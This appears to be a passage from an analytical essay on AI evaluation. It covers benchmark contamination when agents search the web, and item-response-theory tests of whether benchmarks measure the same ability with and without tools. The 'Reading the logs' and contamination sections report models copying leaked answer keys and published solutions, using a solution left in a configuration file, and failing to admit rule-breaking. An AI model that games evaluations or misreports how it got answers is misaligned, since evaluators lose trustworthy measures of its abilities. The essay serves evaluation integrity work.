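A few extra runs would help separate the explanations. The evaluator could give both conditions the same instruction about guessing. They could also use a search tool that returns only documents on unrelated subjects, which would remove most of the distraction but still leave the models with a long, fruitless search. If scores recovered to about 26%, the misleading documents caused the drop. A wrong answer that appears in one of those documents also suggests distraction, while a refusal to answer suggests caution.

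### Questions too new to remember

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about events after the model's training data ends. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of the same name, whose 335 questions each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it.

The researchers started from recent entries in six databases, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They discarded well-known events, which a model might have learned about late in training, and events whose details could still change. Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to solve. One asks for the title of a short film about diaspora, with clues that include a production company named after a 1970s budgeting method.

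Other people checked each question by following the chain of evidence and testing alternative answers that four AI models had proposed. They discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Results for six of these models are below. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than the pass@4 scores above.

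| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are one point apart on BrowseComp and 10.3 points apart on the new questions. We would expect the wider gap on the new questions if MiniMax's BrowseComp score depended more on memory. This comparison doesn't rely on the uneven no-tools settings, so the two experiments have different weaknesses, but both suggest the same explanation.

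The new questions might be harder, so the researchers asked a separate group of people to try both sets. That group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is decent evidence that the two sets are similarly difficult for people, but they may not be for models, all of which used a single search service. If that service covers obscure new pages poorly, scores on the new questions would fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

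The researchers also say that older rankings no longer reliably predict performance, which seems too strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only eleven models, this difference could easily be due to chance, and 0.74 is still fairly high. The standard error of a score near 40% on 335 questions is up to 2.7 points, so the top four models, which scored between 40.0% and 43.2%, are too close to rank.

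### Copies of the answer key

New questions don't help with the many benchmarks whose questions and answers have been online for years. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA. They logged every page the agents retrieved and looked among those pages for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. HLE and GPQA restrict access to their official copies there, but other users had uploaded open ones.

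The table gives the share of questions on which an agent retrieved such a copy.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In some logs, the agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and gave the dataset's answer. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the affected questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro was more than 10 points more accurate. Because the affected questions could have been easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

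That makes it possible to estimate how much the copies raised the overall score:

inflation = share of questions affected × fall in accuracy on them when the copies are blocked

Sonar Pro retrieved a copy for 84 of the 2,500 HLE questions, or 3.36%. Multiplying that share by 15 points gives an inflation of about 0.5 points, or about 13 extra right answers. Even if the agent would have got all 84 wrong without the copies, the inflation could not exceed 3.4 points.

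Half a point is less than the sampling error of an HLE score, but it always shifts scores in the same direction. It could change which of two close models ranks first. If the models in the opening section's table found copies about as often as Perplexity's did, this effect could explain little of their 7- to 17-point tool gains. But nobody has shown that they did, and the companies used different blocklists or didn't describe any.

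The 15-point fall is uncertain because it is based on so few questions. The 3.4-point upper limit also covers only copies on Hugging Face. To look for copies elsewhere, Han and colleagues ran the agents under five conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Result on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest scores |
| No search | Nothing | Far lower |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly below default |
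| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Below default, well above no search |

Sonar Deep Research's HLE score roughly tripled with search. Blocking Hugging Face lowered its score only slightly, so most of that gain came from elsewhere on the web. The result with the date cutoff suggests that some of the gain came from pages published after the test, which could include discussions of its questions. But the difference between the scores with default search and with the date cutoff is a poor measure of leakage on its own, because a date filter also removes legitimate new information and Perplexity's filter relies on dates that some pages lack.

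On GPQA, by contrast, scores barely changed across the five conditions. When agents retrieved a copy of the answers, they were no more accurate than on other questions, or were slightly less accurate. If search hardly helps on a test, copies of the answers can't be inflating the total score by much.

The copies may still have had an effect. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the GPQA questions it had previously found copies of. This drop didn't show up in a comparison between affected and unaffected questions, perhaps because an agent searches longer on hard questions and so finds more copies. Rerunning the same questions with the site blocked avoids that problem.

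### What a list of known sites misses

Han and colleagues' detector looked for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark. It could not detect copies of the benchmark on other sites, and it also counted pages that the agent retrieved but got no useful information from.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a link to a site that may host test material, a page that contains the question's wording without its answer, and a page that contains both. The researchers detected the question's wording by matching text, and used another AI model to judge whether the page also contained the answer. On a sample that people had also labeled, this model identified 83% of the leaked answers and produced no false positives.

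Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, was tested on six sets of mostly medical questions. A suspicious link alone was a poor sign of cheating. On two of the older sets, the agent was about 4 or 5 points less accurate when such a link appeared. Finding pages with the question but no answer didn't consistently help either. When the agent found both the question and its answer, its accuracy was usually above 90%.

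Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams that study websites have copied widely. The agent found the question with its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%, and got about 95% of those right. When it found only a suspicious link, it got 84% right. If the two groups of questions were otherwise equally hard, the leaks raised its total score by about 2.5 points, which is 24% of the 10.5-point difference. If search would not have helped at all with the leaked questions without the leaks, the figure is closer to 5 points. Search raised the agent's total by 15 points, so even on this test, most of the gain probably didn't come from leaks.

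Wang and colleagues state that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%). The two scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most about 2 points.

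A high leak rate can also have little effect on the total score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leaks could hardly raise its score because it already answered almost every question correctly without search, but they made the with-search score nearly useless as evidence of research skill.

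A year earlier, Han and colleagues had found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tests and agents were different. But an evaluator who had checked only for Hugging Face links might well have concluded that Gemini's search was free of contamination.

Restricting an agent to respectable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks, because the risk depends on whether the test and the search engine share a source. Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it had leaks on 65 of 100 by one of the paper's counts and 78% by another.

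### Reading the logs

Judging by logs from other kinds of test, successful copying is usually rare. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past evaluations. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, it found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up a published solution, and one where o3 did. On 498 tasks from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

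CAISI had allowed internet access on the coding test so that models could install software. It learned that other evaluators ran the same test offline only by reading their published logs. Even with the internet off, a model may find the answer in the test's own files. CAISI found that it had accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file, and that models had discovered it.

To search that many logs, CAISI used AI reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three models read each log along with a list of forbidden shortcuts and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed the successful ones. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some cases, so its counts are minimums.

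Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that on HLE with tools, the company blocked known sources of leaked answers, had another Claude model review every log, and marked an answer wrong if a person confirmed that it was leaked. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

The improved detector also found unintended solutions on BrowseComp. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent run, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

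The rerun illustrates why a leaked answer in the log doesn't prove that the model needed it. Even the three correct answers the model lost in the rerun may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

The log of what a model retrieved is more reliable than the model's own account of where its answer came from. In cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model examined sometimes tried to get around the rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't consistently admit this when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

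With full logs and a no-tools run on the same questions, an evaluator can sort each correct answer roughly as follows.

| Question and answer on a retrieved page? | Right without tools? | Supporting page retrieved? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Possibly copied, so block the page and rerun |
| No | Yes | No | Memory or reasoning |
| No | Yes | Yes | Memory, evidence or both |
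| No | No | Yes | Probably evidence |
| No | No | No | A lucky guess, or a page the review missed |

On a benchmark that models can mostly answer from memory, many answers will fall in the row where the model could have used either memory or evidence. Removing the supporting page and rerunning those questions would help show which it used, subject to the cautions about distraction above. Repeating the no-tools run several times also helps.

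### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies for copied answers do nothing about memory. Only new questions deal with both, and only for a while.

| Remedy | Effect on copied answers | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Reduces them | None |
| Log review and rescoring | Reduces them | None |
| Fixed document collection | Prevents them if it contains no copies | None |
| New questions | Prevents them until copies spread | Prevents it until training data catches up |
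| Private questions | Prevents them while the questions stay private | Models may still know the facts |

A blocklist is the method that takes the least effort. Anthropic's list for HLE blocks all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, and individual papers and forum posts. Someone has to find a leaked answer before they can block the page it is on, so the list misses leaks that nobody has found. Blocking whole sites can also remove legitimate sources. Two laboratories with different lists are running different tests, so each needs to publish its list.

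Many benchmark creators include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues found that people who re-uploaded HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed the string. The researchers recommend combining several imperfect filters, including a search of retrieved pages for the exact wording of the questions.

Log review catches leaks on sites that nobody thought to block, but it takes more work. Wang and colleagues spent $221 of their $858 budget on the AI judge. Log review also requires full logs, and many commercial research agents show only their final answer and a list of links.

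The evaluator then has to decide what to do with flagged answers. Anthropic's 11 cases from the run with several agents show how much the choice matters.

| Treatment of the 11 flagged answers | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | 86.81% |
| Remove the questions from the test | 86.69% |
| Block the leaks and rerun | 86.57% |
| Mark them all wrong | 85.94% |

Rerunning the question seems fairest, because it gives the model a chance to solve it properly. Marking every attempt that broke the rules wrong prevents a model from gaining by breaking them, but it also denies credit to a model that had already solved the question. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding such attempts when they are rare and failing them automatically when they are common. It adds that the instructions should state the rules clearly, since some of CAISI's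 own instructions had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions.

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, it allows models to install software and visit a list of approved sites, because models had also used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. A list of approved sites is much stricter than a blocklist, but the resulting scores may understate what a model could do with the whole web.

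A fixed collection of documents lets every model search the same pages and lets others repeat the test later, but building one takes a lot of work. For BrowseComp-Plus, 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking documents. The researchers also had to drop 436 of the original questions because they couldn't retrieve the pages or find enough evidence. The remaining questions may be easier than the full set, since an AI model or a student could document the answer to each.

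The score also depends on the program that searches the collection. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a program that matches documents by meaning. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. Giving models the same documents is therefore not enough, and Chen and colleagues recommend comparing them with the same search program.

A collection of 100,000 documents is also tiny compared with the web. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on larger ones. It pairs a snapshot of about 6 million Wikipedia articles with 232 questions. For another collection, of 553 million general web documents, it uses only the BrowseComp-Plus questions that those documents can fully support. A collection that large is more realistic, but nobody can check it by hand, so an evaluator should first search it for copies of the questions.

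None of these measures removes what a model learned in training. MiniMax scored 44.5% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools, so any evaluation that uses a fixed document collection should also include a no-tools run.

Questions about new facts need constant replacement. LiveBrowseComp had three people do every check on each question and a fourth settle disagreements, and still produced only 335 questions. Its facts were new in the first half of 2026, and later models may have learned them in training. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where a browsing model might find them. An easy check is to rerun the no-tools condition with each new model. If the score rises well above 2%, models are answering from memory too often for the benchmark to show that a correct answer came from browsing.

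Private questions stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes or confirm that every model got the same treatment. Publishing the logs would help outsiders do this, but it would also reveal the questions. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative part of the test and keeping the rest hidden. Browsing can leak even hidden questions, because a model often types much of the question into a search engine, and the search company can keep the query.

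## Testing whether questions measure the same thing in both conditions

Logs can show where each answer came from, but not whether the test as a whole still measures the same ability. Search might make every question a little easier, or make half of them trivial and leave the rest unchanged, and the total score could rise by the same amount either way. Psychometricians distinguish these cases by testing for measurement invariance. When a single question lacks invariance, they call it differential item functioning (DIF).

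### The formal definition

The usual definition goes back to Gideon Mellenbergh in 1989 and William Meredith in 1993. A test is invariant across conditions if

P(X = x | θ, c) = P(X = x | θ)

Here X stands for the answers, θ (theta) for the test taker's ability and *c* for the condition. A test is invariant if, once we know the ability, knowing the condition doesn't help us predict the answers. Scores on an invariant test can still differ between conditions. If a longer time limit made a model better at everything the test measures, its score would rise, but the test could still be invariant because the whole rise would come from the increase in ability.

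To check this, we need a formula that connects ability to answers. Item response theory supplies several, and the two-parameter model is a common choice:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject, Halpin explains that a question's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. With a discrimination of 1, a test taker has a 73% chance if their ability is one logit above the question's difficulty and a 27% chance if it is one logit below.

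Invariance comes in levels, and each supports more comparisons than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both conditions | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which ability | Describing the test in the same terms |
| Metric | The above, and every discrimination | Comparing the gaps between models |
| Scalar | The above, and every difficulty | Comparing the models' levels of ability |

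If a test has only metric invariance, a one-logit gap between two models means the same thing with tools as without them, so we can tell whether tools narrowed the gap. We would need scalar invariance to say that either model's ability had risen, because otherwise the questions might have become easier. The same requirement applies to comparisons between people and machines. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models tests designed for humans, says that comparisons between populations are valid only if invariance holds, and shows that it doesn't hold on a personality test.

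### One question to look up and one to reason through

For example, a model might have an ability of 0 and face two questions, each with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. The first asks for an obscure fact, and search lowers its difficulty to −1. The second asks for a derivation that nobody has published, and search lowers its difficulty only to 0.9.

| Question | Difficulty, no tools | Difficulty, with search | Chance of success, no tools | Chance of success, with search |
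|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 27% | 29% |

The model gains 46 points on the look-up question and 2 on the reasoning question, so its overall gain depends mostly on the share of each kind in the test. If 80% of the questions are look-ups, the model gains about 37 points. With an even split it gains 24, and with 20% look-ups it gains about 11. Two benchmarks can therefore show very different tool gains for the same model and search engine, even when search helps equally on each kind of question, only because they contain different mixes of questions.

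A standard way to detect DIF is a logistic regression for each question:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂c + β₃(θ × c)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, and *c* is 0 without tools and 1 with them. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the question has no DIF. If only β₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, so search shifts the logit by the same amount at every ability. In the example, β₂ is 2 for the look-up question and 0.1 for the reasoning question.

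If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning the effect of search depends on the model's ability. Suppose a third question has β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.4 and β₃ = −0.6.

| Model's ability | No tools | With search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | +23 |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | −4 |

The weaker models gain a lot from search on this question, perhaps because they find a page with a useful hint. The strongest model does slightly worse with search, perhaps because the same page leads it to abandon a correct argument. An average over the three models would show a gain of about 10 points and hide the strongest model's loss.

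A question can show DIF and still be a good question. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias, or an unfair advantage for one group. Anyone would expect a look-up question to get easier with search. It becomes a problem when someone uses it as evidence that the model reasons better with tools.

A very powerful tool causes a different problem by making questions too easy to distinguish between models. If search lowered the look-up question's difficulty to −6, models with abilities of −1 and 1 would succeed 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 12% and 50% without search. For a model with an ability of 0, the question would provide about 1/80 as much information about ability with search as without it, so a test would need about 80 times as many such questions to measure the model as precisely. The ARC-AGI-3 scores with each company's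 own adapter had much the same problem because nearly all were close to 100%.

### More able or facing easier questions

The regression requires each model's ability in each condition, which is hard to obtain because item response theory has no natural zero. Adding one logit to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted answer the same. We therefore cannot tell from the answers whether every question became one logit easier or every model became one logit more able.

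In the example, search raised the logit of success by 2 on the look-up question and by 0.1 on the reasoning question. At least three explanations fit these results equally well.

| What we assume | Change in ability | Change in look-up difficulty | Change in reasoning difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is the same in both conditions | 0 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| The reasoning question didn't change | +0.1 | −1.9 | 0 |
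| The look-up question didn't change | +2.0 | 0 | +1.9 |

The answers are consistent with the third account, although it sounds absurd that search would make the model far more able and the reasoning question far harder. To choose between the accounts, we need some questions, called anchor items, that we know behave the same way in both conditions. Halpin describes the problem as circular, because we have to assume that some questions have no DIF before we can test the others for it.

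A careless analysis also tends to produce the third account. Simple DIF tests often use the total score as a stand-in for ability. If most of the questions are look-ups, search inflates the total, so the test matches each model with search to a more able model without it. The reasoning questions then appear to get harder with search, and the look-ups appear almost unchanged.

A common remedy is purification. The analyst tests each question using all the others as anchors, removes any that show DIF from the anchor set, and tests again. This works reasonably well when only a few questions have changed. On a factual benchmark with web search, most questions have probably changed, and purification can then keep the changed questions as anchors and discard the unchanged ones.

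A model's weights are identical in both conditions, so an evaluator could define its ability as identical too and attribute every change in score to the questions. This argument isn't available when comparing groups of people. The definition is defensible, but it ignores the extra turns and tokens that usually come with tools, which could help on every question. Anchor items, here questions that search can't help with, can measure this effect. If a model gains on them, something other than search must have caused the gain.

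### Choosing anchor questions and checking them

Which questions make good anchors depends on the tools. Web search probably won't help with a proof about a newly invented algebraic structure, since no page discusses it, but a model with a code interpreter might solve it by checking every case. Neither tool is likely to help with a question about how a character in an unpublished story feels. A calculation that states all its constants may be a good anchor if the model can only search, but not if it can run Python.

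The evaluator should choose the anchors before seeing any results, preferably by having two people classify the questions independently. If the evaluator picks the questions whose scores changed least, the anchors will look stable partly by luck. If the anchors have to be chosen using results, the evaluator should check the choice on other models.

Anchors also need to be neither too easy nor too hard. A question that every model fails in both conditions is stable only because it is too hard to measure ability in this range. Two anchors are enough in principle to fix the scale of the two-parameter model, but in practice an evaluator needs many more. Suppose ten models answer 20 anchors once in each condition, and ordinary variation between runs changes 8% of the outcomes. The standard error of the average change is then about 2 points, even if every answer is independent, so the evaluator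 could not reliably distinguish a real gain of 2 points on the anchors from ordinary variation.

The matched conditions described earlier offer several checks on whether a tool really can't help:

- Put the tool's output in the prompt. If accuracy on a supposed anchor rises, the output contains something useful.
- Compare the working tool with a dummy that returns nothing. Accuracy on anchors should be about the same, although a dummy can cause trouble of its own.
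- Read the logs for anchors that a model gained. A page with a worked solution disqualifies the question.
- Leave out each anchor in turn and repeat the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it rests too heavily on one question.

Tools can also make an anchor harder. A model might spend most of its tokens on fruitless searches and run out before it finishes the derivation. The lower score is useful information about the condition, but the evaluator can't treat it as a fall in the model's underlying ability. The evaluator can rerun the anchors with a larger token budget to check whether the loss disappears.

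### Few models, closely related

The methods so far come from testing people, where a study might have thousands of test takers and 40 questions. AI evaluations often have few test takers and many questions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried the two-parameter model with 15 AI models, although the usual recommendation is at least 200 test takers. The fit had not converged after two million function evaluations. Its difficulty estimates ran from about −32 to 25 logits, which is nonsense on a scale where an average test taker is almost certain to fail a question at 5. A simpler model that gives every question the same discrimination did converge, and it ranked the 15 AI models correctly.

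A question's difficulty or slope can lack a finite estimate even when the rest of the statistical model fits without trouble. If every AI model passes a question, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the fit. If a question perfectly separates strong AI models from weak ones, a steeper curve always fits better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes both problems and notes that small samples of AI models make them more likely. Tools will often cause the first problem on easy look-up questions.

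Adding questions doesn't solve this. In simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), more questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the estimates of question difficulty and discrimination, which improved with more models. Testing for DIF depends on those question estimates, so it benefits more from adding models, even though new questions are cheaper.

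A rough calculation shows how much it matters. Lord's test, a simple test for a change in difficulty, divides the change by its standard error:

z = (difficulty with tools − difficulty without) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If twelve models with abilities all near 0 answer the look-up question from the example, the estimate of its difficulty in each condition has a standard error of about 0.65 logits. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.92, so a change must exceed about 1.8 logits to be significant. The look-up question's true change of 2 would pass that threshold only a little more than half the time. With 100 models the threshold falls to about 0.6. Nearly 4,000 models would be needed to lower it to 0.1, the size of the reasoning question's change.

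These figures assume that the estimates in the two conditions are independent. Because the same models answer the questions in both conditions, the errors are probably positively correlated, which makes the test somewhat more sensitive than the calculation suggests. But the models are also related to each other. If the twelve come from four companies, three from each, and the quirks of models from the same company have a correlation of 0.5 on a question, the twelve provide about as much information as six unrelated models.

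*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence about small samples. The researchers estimated difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. This suggests that one odd model wouldn't change the estimates much, but each new set used 11 of the same 12 models, so it would agree closely with the original even if both were wrong about the next model to come out. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results for both questions and rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow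 a bell curve. DIF compares two sets of difficulties, so unreliable estimates affect it more than they affect a ranking.

Running 12 models 20 times each gives 12 test takers, not 240. Repeated runs measure one model's chance of success on a question more precisely, but they don't show how a different model would respond, and they may not show how the same model would respond after a small change. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated answers to one wording of a question with answers to different wordings of it. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Treating reruns as new test takers will therefore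 make findings of differential item functioning (DIF) look far more certain than they are.

Models don't always use the tools they have, a complication with no close equivalent in a proctored exam. In the example, a model with an ability of 0 that always searches for the obscure fact succeeds 73% of the time. One that searches in half of its attempts succeeds 50% of the time, as if the question's difficulty were 0 instead of −1. The question's difficulty with tools therefore depends partly on how often the model searches. Requiring at least one search in every attempt gives a cleaner comparison, but users may never choose that condition.

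### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to have directly tested invariance between tool and no-tool conditions, but several recent studies are similar enough to suggest what such a test would find.

The clearest application of DIF to language models concerns translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages, so each model could be compared with itself, as it would be in a test of tools. They used MGSM, which has school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and seven of the languages in Global MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. They took as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, then tested how much the difficulty of each remaining question changed relative to English.

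On average, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). On the flagged questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of questions with DIF on MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest share in mathematics (63%).

The exact percentages are doubtful because the researchers chose their anchors from the same results they then tested. They also used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which may handle Swahili less well than the leading systems do. But translators try to keep each question's difficulty the same, and a third to a half of the questions still changed in difficulty. Web search is supposed to change what a model can answer, so it probably changes the difficulty of at least as many.

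Discrimination, or how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages on the mathematics questions was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If tools have a similar effect, metric invariance could fail along with scalar invariance, and even the gaps between models would be hard to compare with and without tools.

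Total scores can hide changes of this kind. For each question, Faghih and colleagues measured the share of equivalent wordings that a model answered correctly. Switching on the reasoning mode in Alibaba's Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by only 3 points on average, but they answered 25% of the questions more reliably and 32% less reliably. The comparison didn't adjust for ability, so it wasn't a formal test of DIF.

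Another group of studies separates the model from its scaffold, which is another word for a harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat a coding agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adds a third term for each particular pairing, since a scaffold may suit one model better than another:

logit P(success) = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

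Across 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular combination of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which made it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate these effects better, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. That group had only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the model's true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many more models ran in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 88% and the scaffold for 8%.

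The term for model-scaffold pairs was small but statistically necessary on both benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold. GPT-4o scored 26% with the same scaffold, one of its worst results, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. Part of the term could also reflect ordinary variation between runs or unrecorded differences in settings.

A more basic limitation for testing tools is that these studies give each task the same difficulty in every scaffold, which assumes the invariance we want to test. If a scaffold's search tool helped only with bugs in large projects, the improvement would appear in the formula as a general increase in ability. The scaffolds also differ in prompts, retries and memory, and none of the results isolates the effect of access to a tool.

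*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, because it runs every model in every scaffold on a fixed set of tasks. Someone could use the same design with a single scaffold, switching one tool on and off.

### Working with the models available

An evaluator with a dozen models can't test 2,500 questions individually, but can test them in a few groups. The obvious way to group them is by which tools could help: search, code, both or neither. In the example, the change in a single look-up question had a standard error of about 0.92 logits with twelve models. If 50 similar look-ups all shift by the same amount and the answers are independent, the standard error of their average change is about 0.13. Under the same assumptions, twelve models could detect a shift of 0.1 with around 320 reasoning questions. Detecting that shift on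 a single question would take nearly 4,000 models.

That precision applies only to these twelve models. Another model could gain more or less, depending on how much the gains vary between models. Grouping can also hide opposite changes. If search makes half the reasoning questions easier and half harder, the group's average may barely move. Evaluators should check how much the changes vary within each group before relying on its average.

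A hierarchical model estimates the group averages and the spread together. One version for tools would be

logit P(correct) = θₘ − bⱼ + c × (gₖ + uₘ + vⱼ)

The first two terms are the ability of model *m* and the difficulty of question *j* without tools. The other terms apply only when tools are on. The average effect on the question's group is gₖ, the model's departure from that average is uₘ, and the question's own departure is vⱼ. A large spread in vⱼ means that the groups don't capture some of the differences in how tools affect questions. A model that is unusually good at searching may gain more from tools on look-up questions than on others, so the evaluator should add a term for each combination of model and group if there are enough models to estimate it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US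 standards agency NIST, recommends this family of models for benchmarks because the models estimate question difficulty and divide the variation among its sources.

Hierarchical models pull uncertain estimates toward the average, which prevents extreme difficulty estimates such as −32 when data are scarce. But a question with few answers will then seem to behave like its group whether or not it does. In Bulut's full set of SWE-bench runs, most models had only one scaffold, so the statistical assumptions mostly determined how performance was divided between model and scaffold. Running every model in both conditions avoids this particular problem.

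Broken runs can distort results more than small samples do. Bulut removed two runs whose files disagreed with their reported scores, including one that marked every task as failed. Keeping them would have made the variation between pairs more than five times as large. In a test of tools, an afternoon-long search outage could look like a strong interaction between models and questions, so evaluators should check the totals before fitting a statistical model.

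If some questions shift and others don't, the evaluator can use partial invariance, which holds the difficulties of the stable questions (the anchors) equal in both conditions and lets the others change. In Halpin's example, two of eight questions on a depression questionnaire had differential item functioning (DIF). One asked whether the person goes to their room and cries, and females gave higher answers than equally depressed males. Letting those two questions differ between the sexes changed the estimated difference in depression.

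In AI evaluations, partial invariance would let evaluators keep look-up questions in the test without inflating the estimate of reasoning. The comparison of ability across conditions then depends entirely on the anchors, however many questions the benchmark has. HLE probably contains enough derivation questions to provide some anchors. SimpleQA and BrowseComp consist of questions whose answers are on the web, so an evaluator would have to add anchors from elsewhere, and those anchors might not measure the same ability.

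With so few models, giving all questions in a group the same discrimination is safer. This rules out finding non-uniform DIF, but that matters little if the aim is to rank models. On SWE-bench Verified, ability estimates from the simpler and the two-parameter statistical models had a correlation of 0.995. An evaluator who suspects that tools help weak models more can split the models into two or three bands by no-tools ability and compare their gains on each group of questions. It is best to form the bands from a separate no-tools run, so that luck in a single run isn't mistaken for an effect of tools.

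### Whether ability with tools is a different construct

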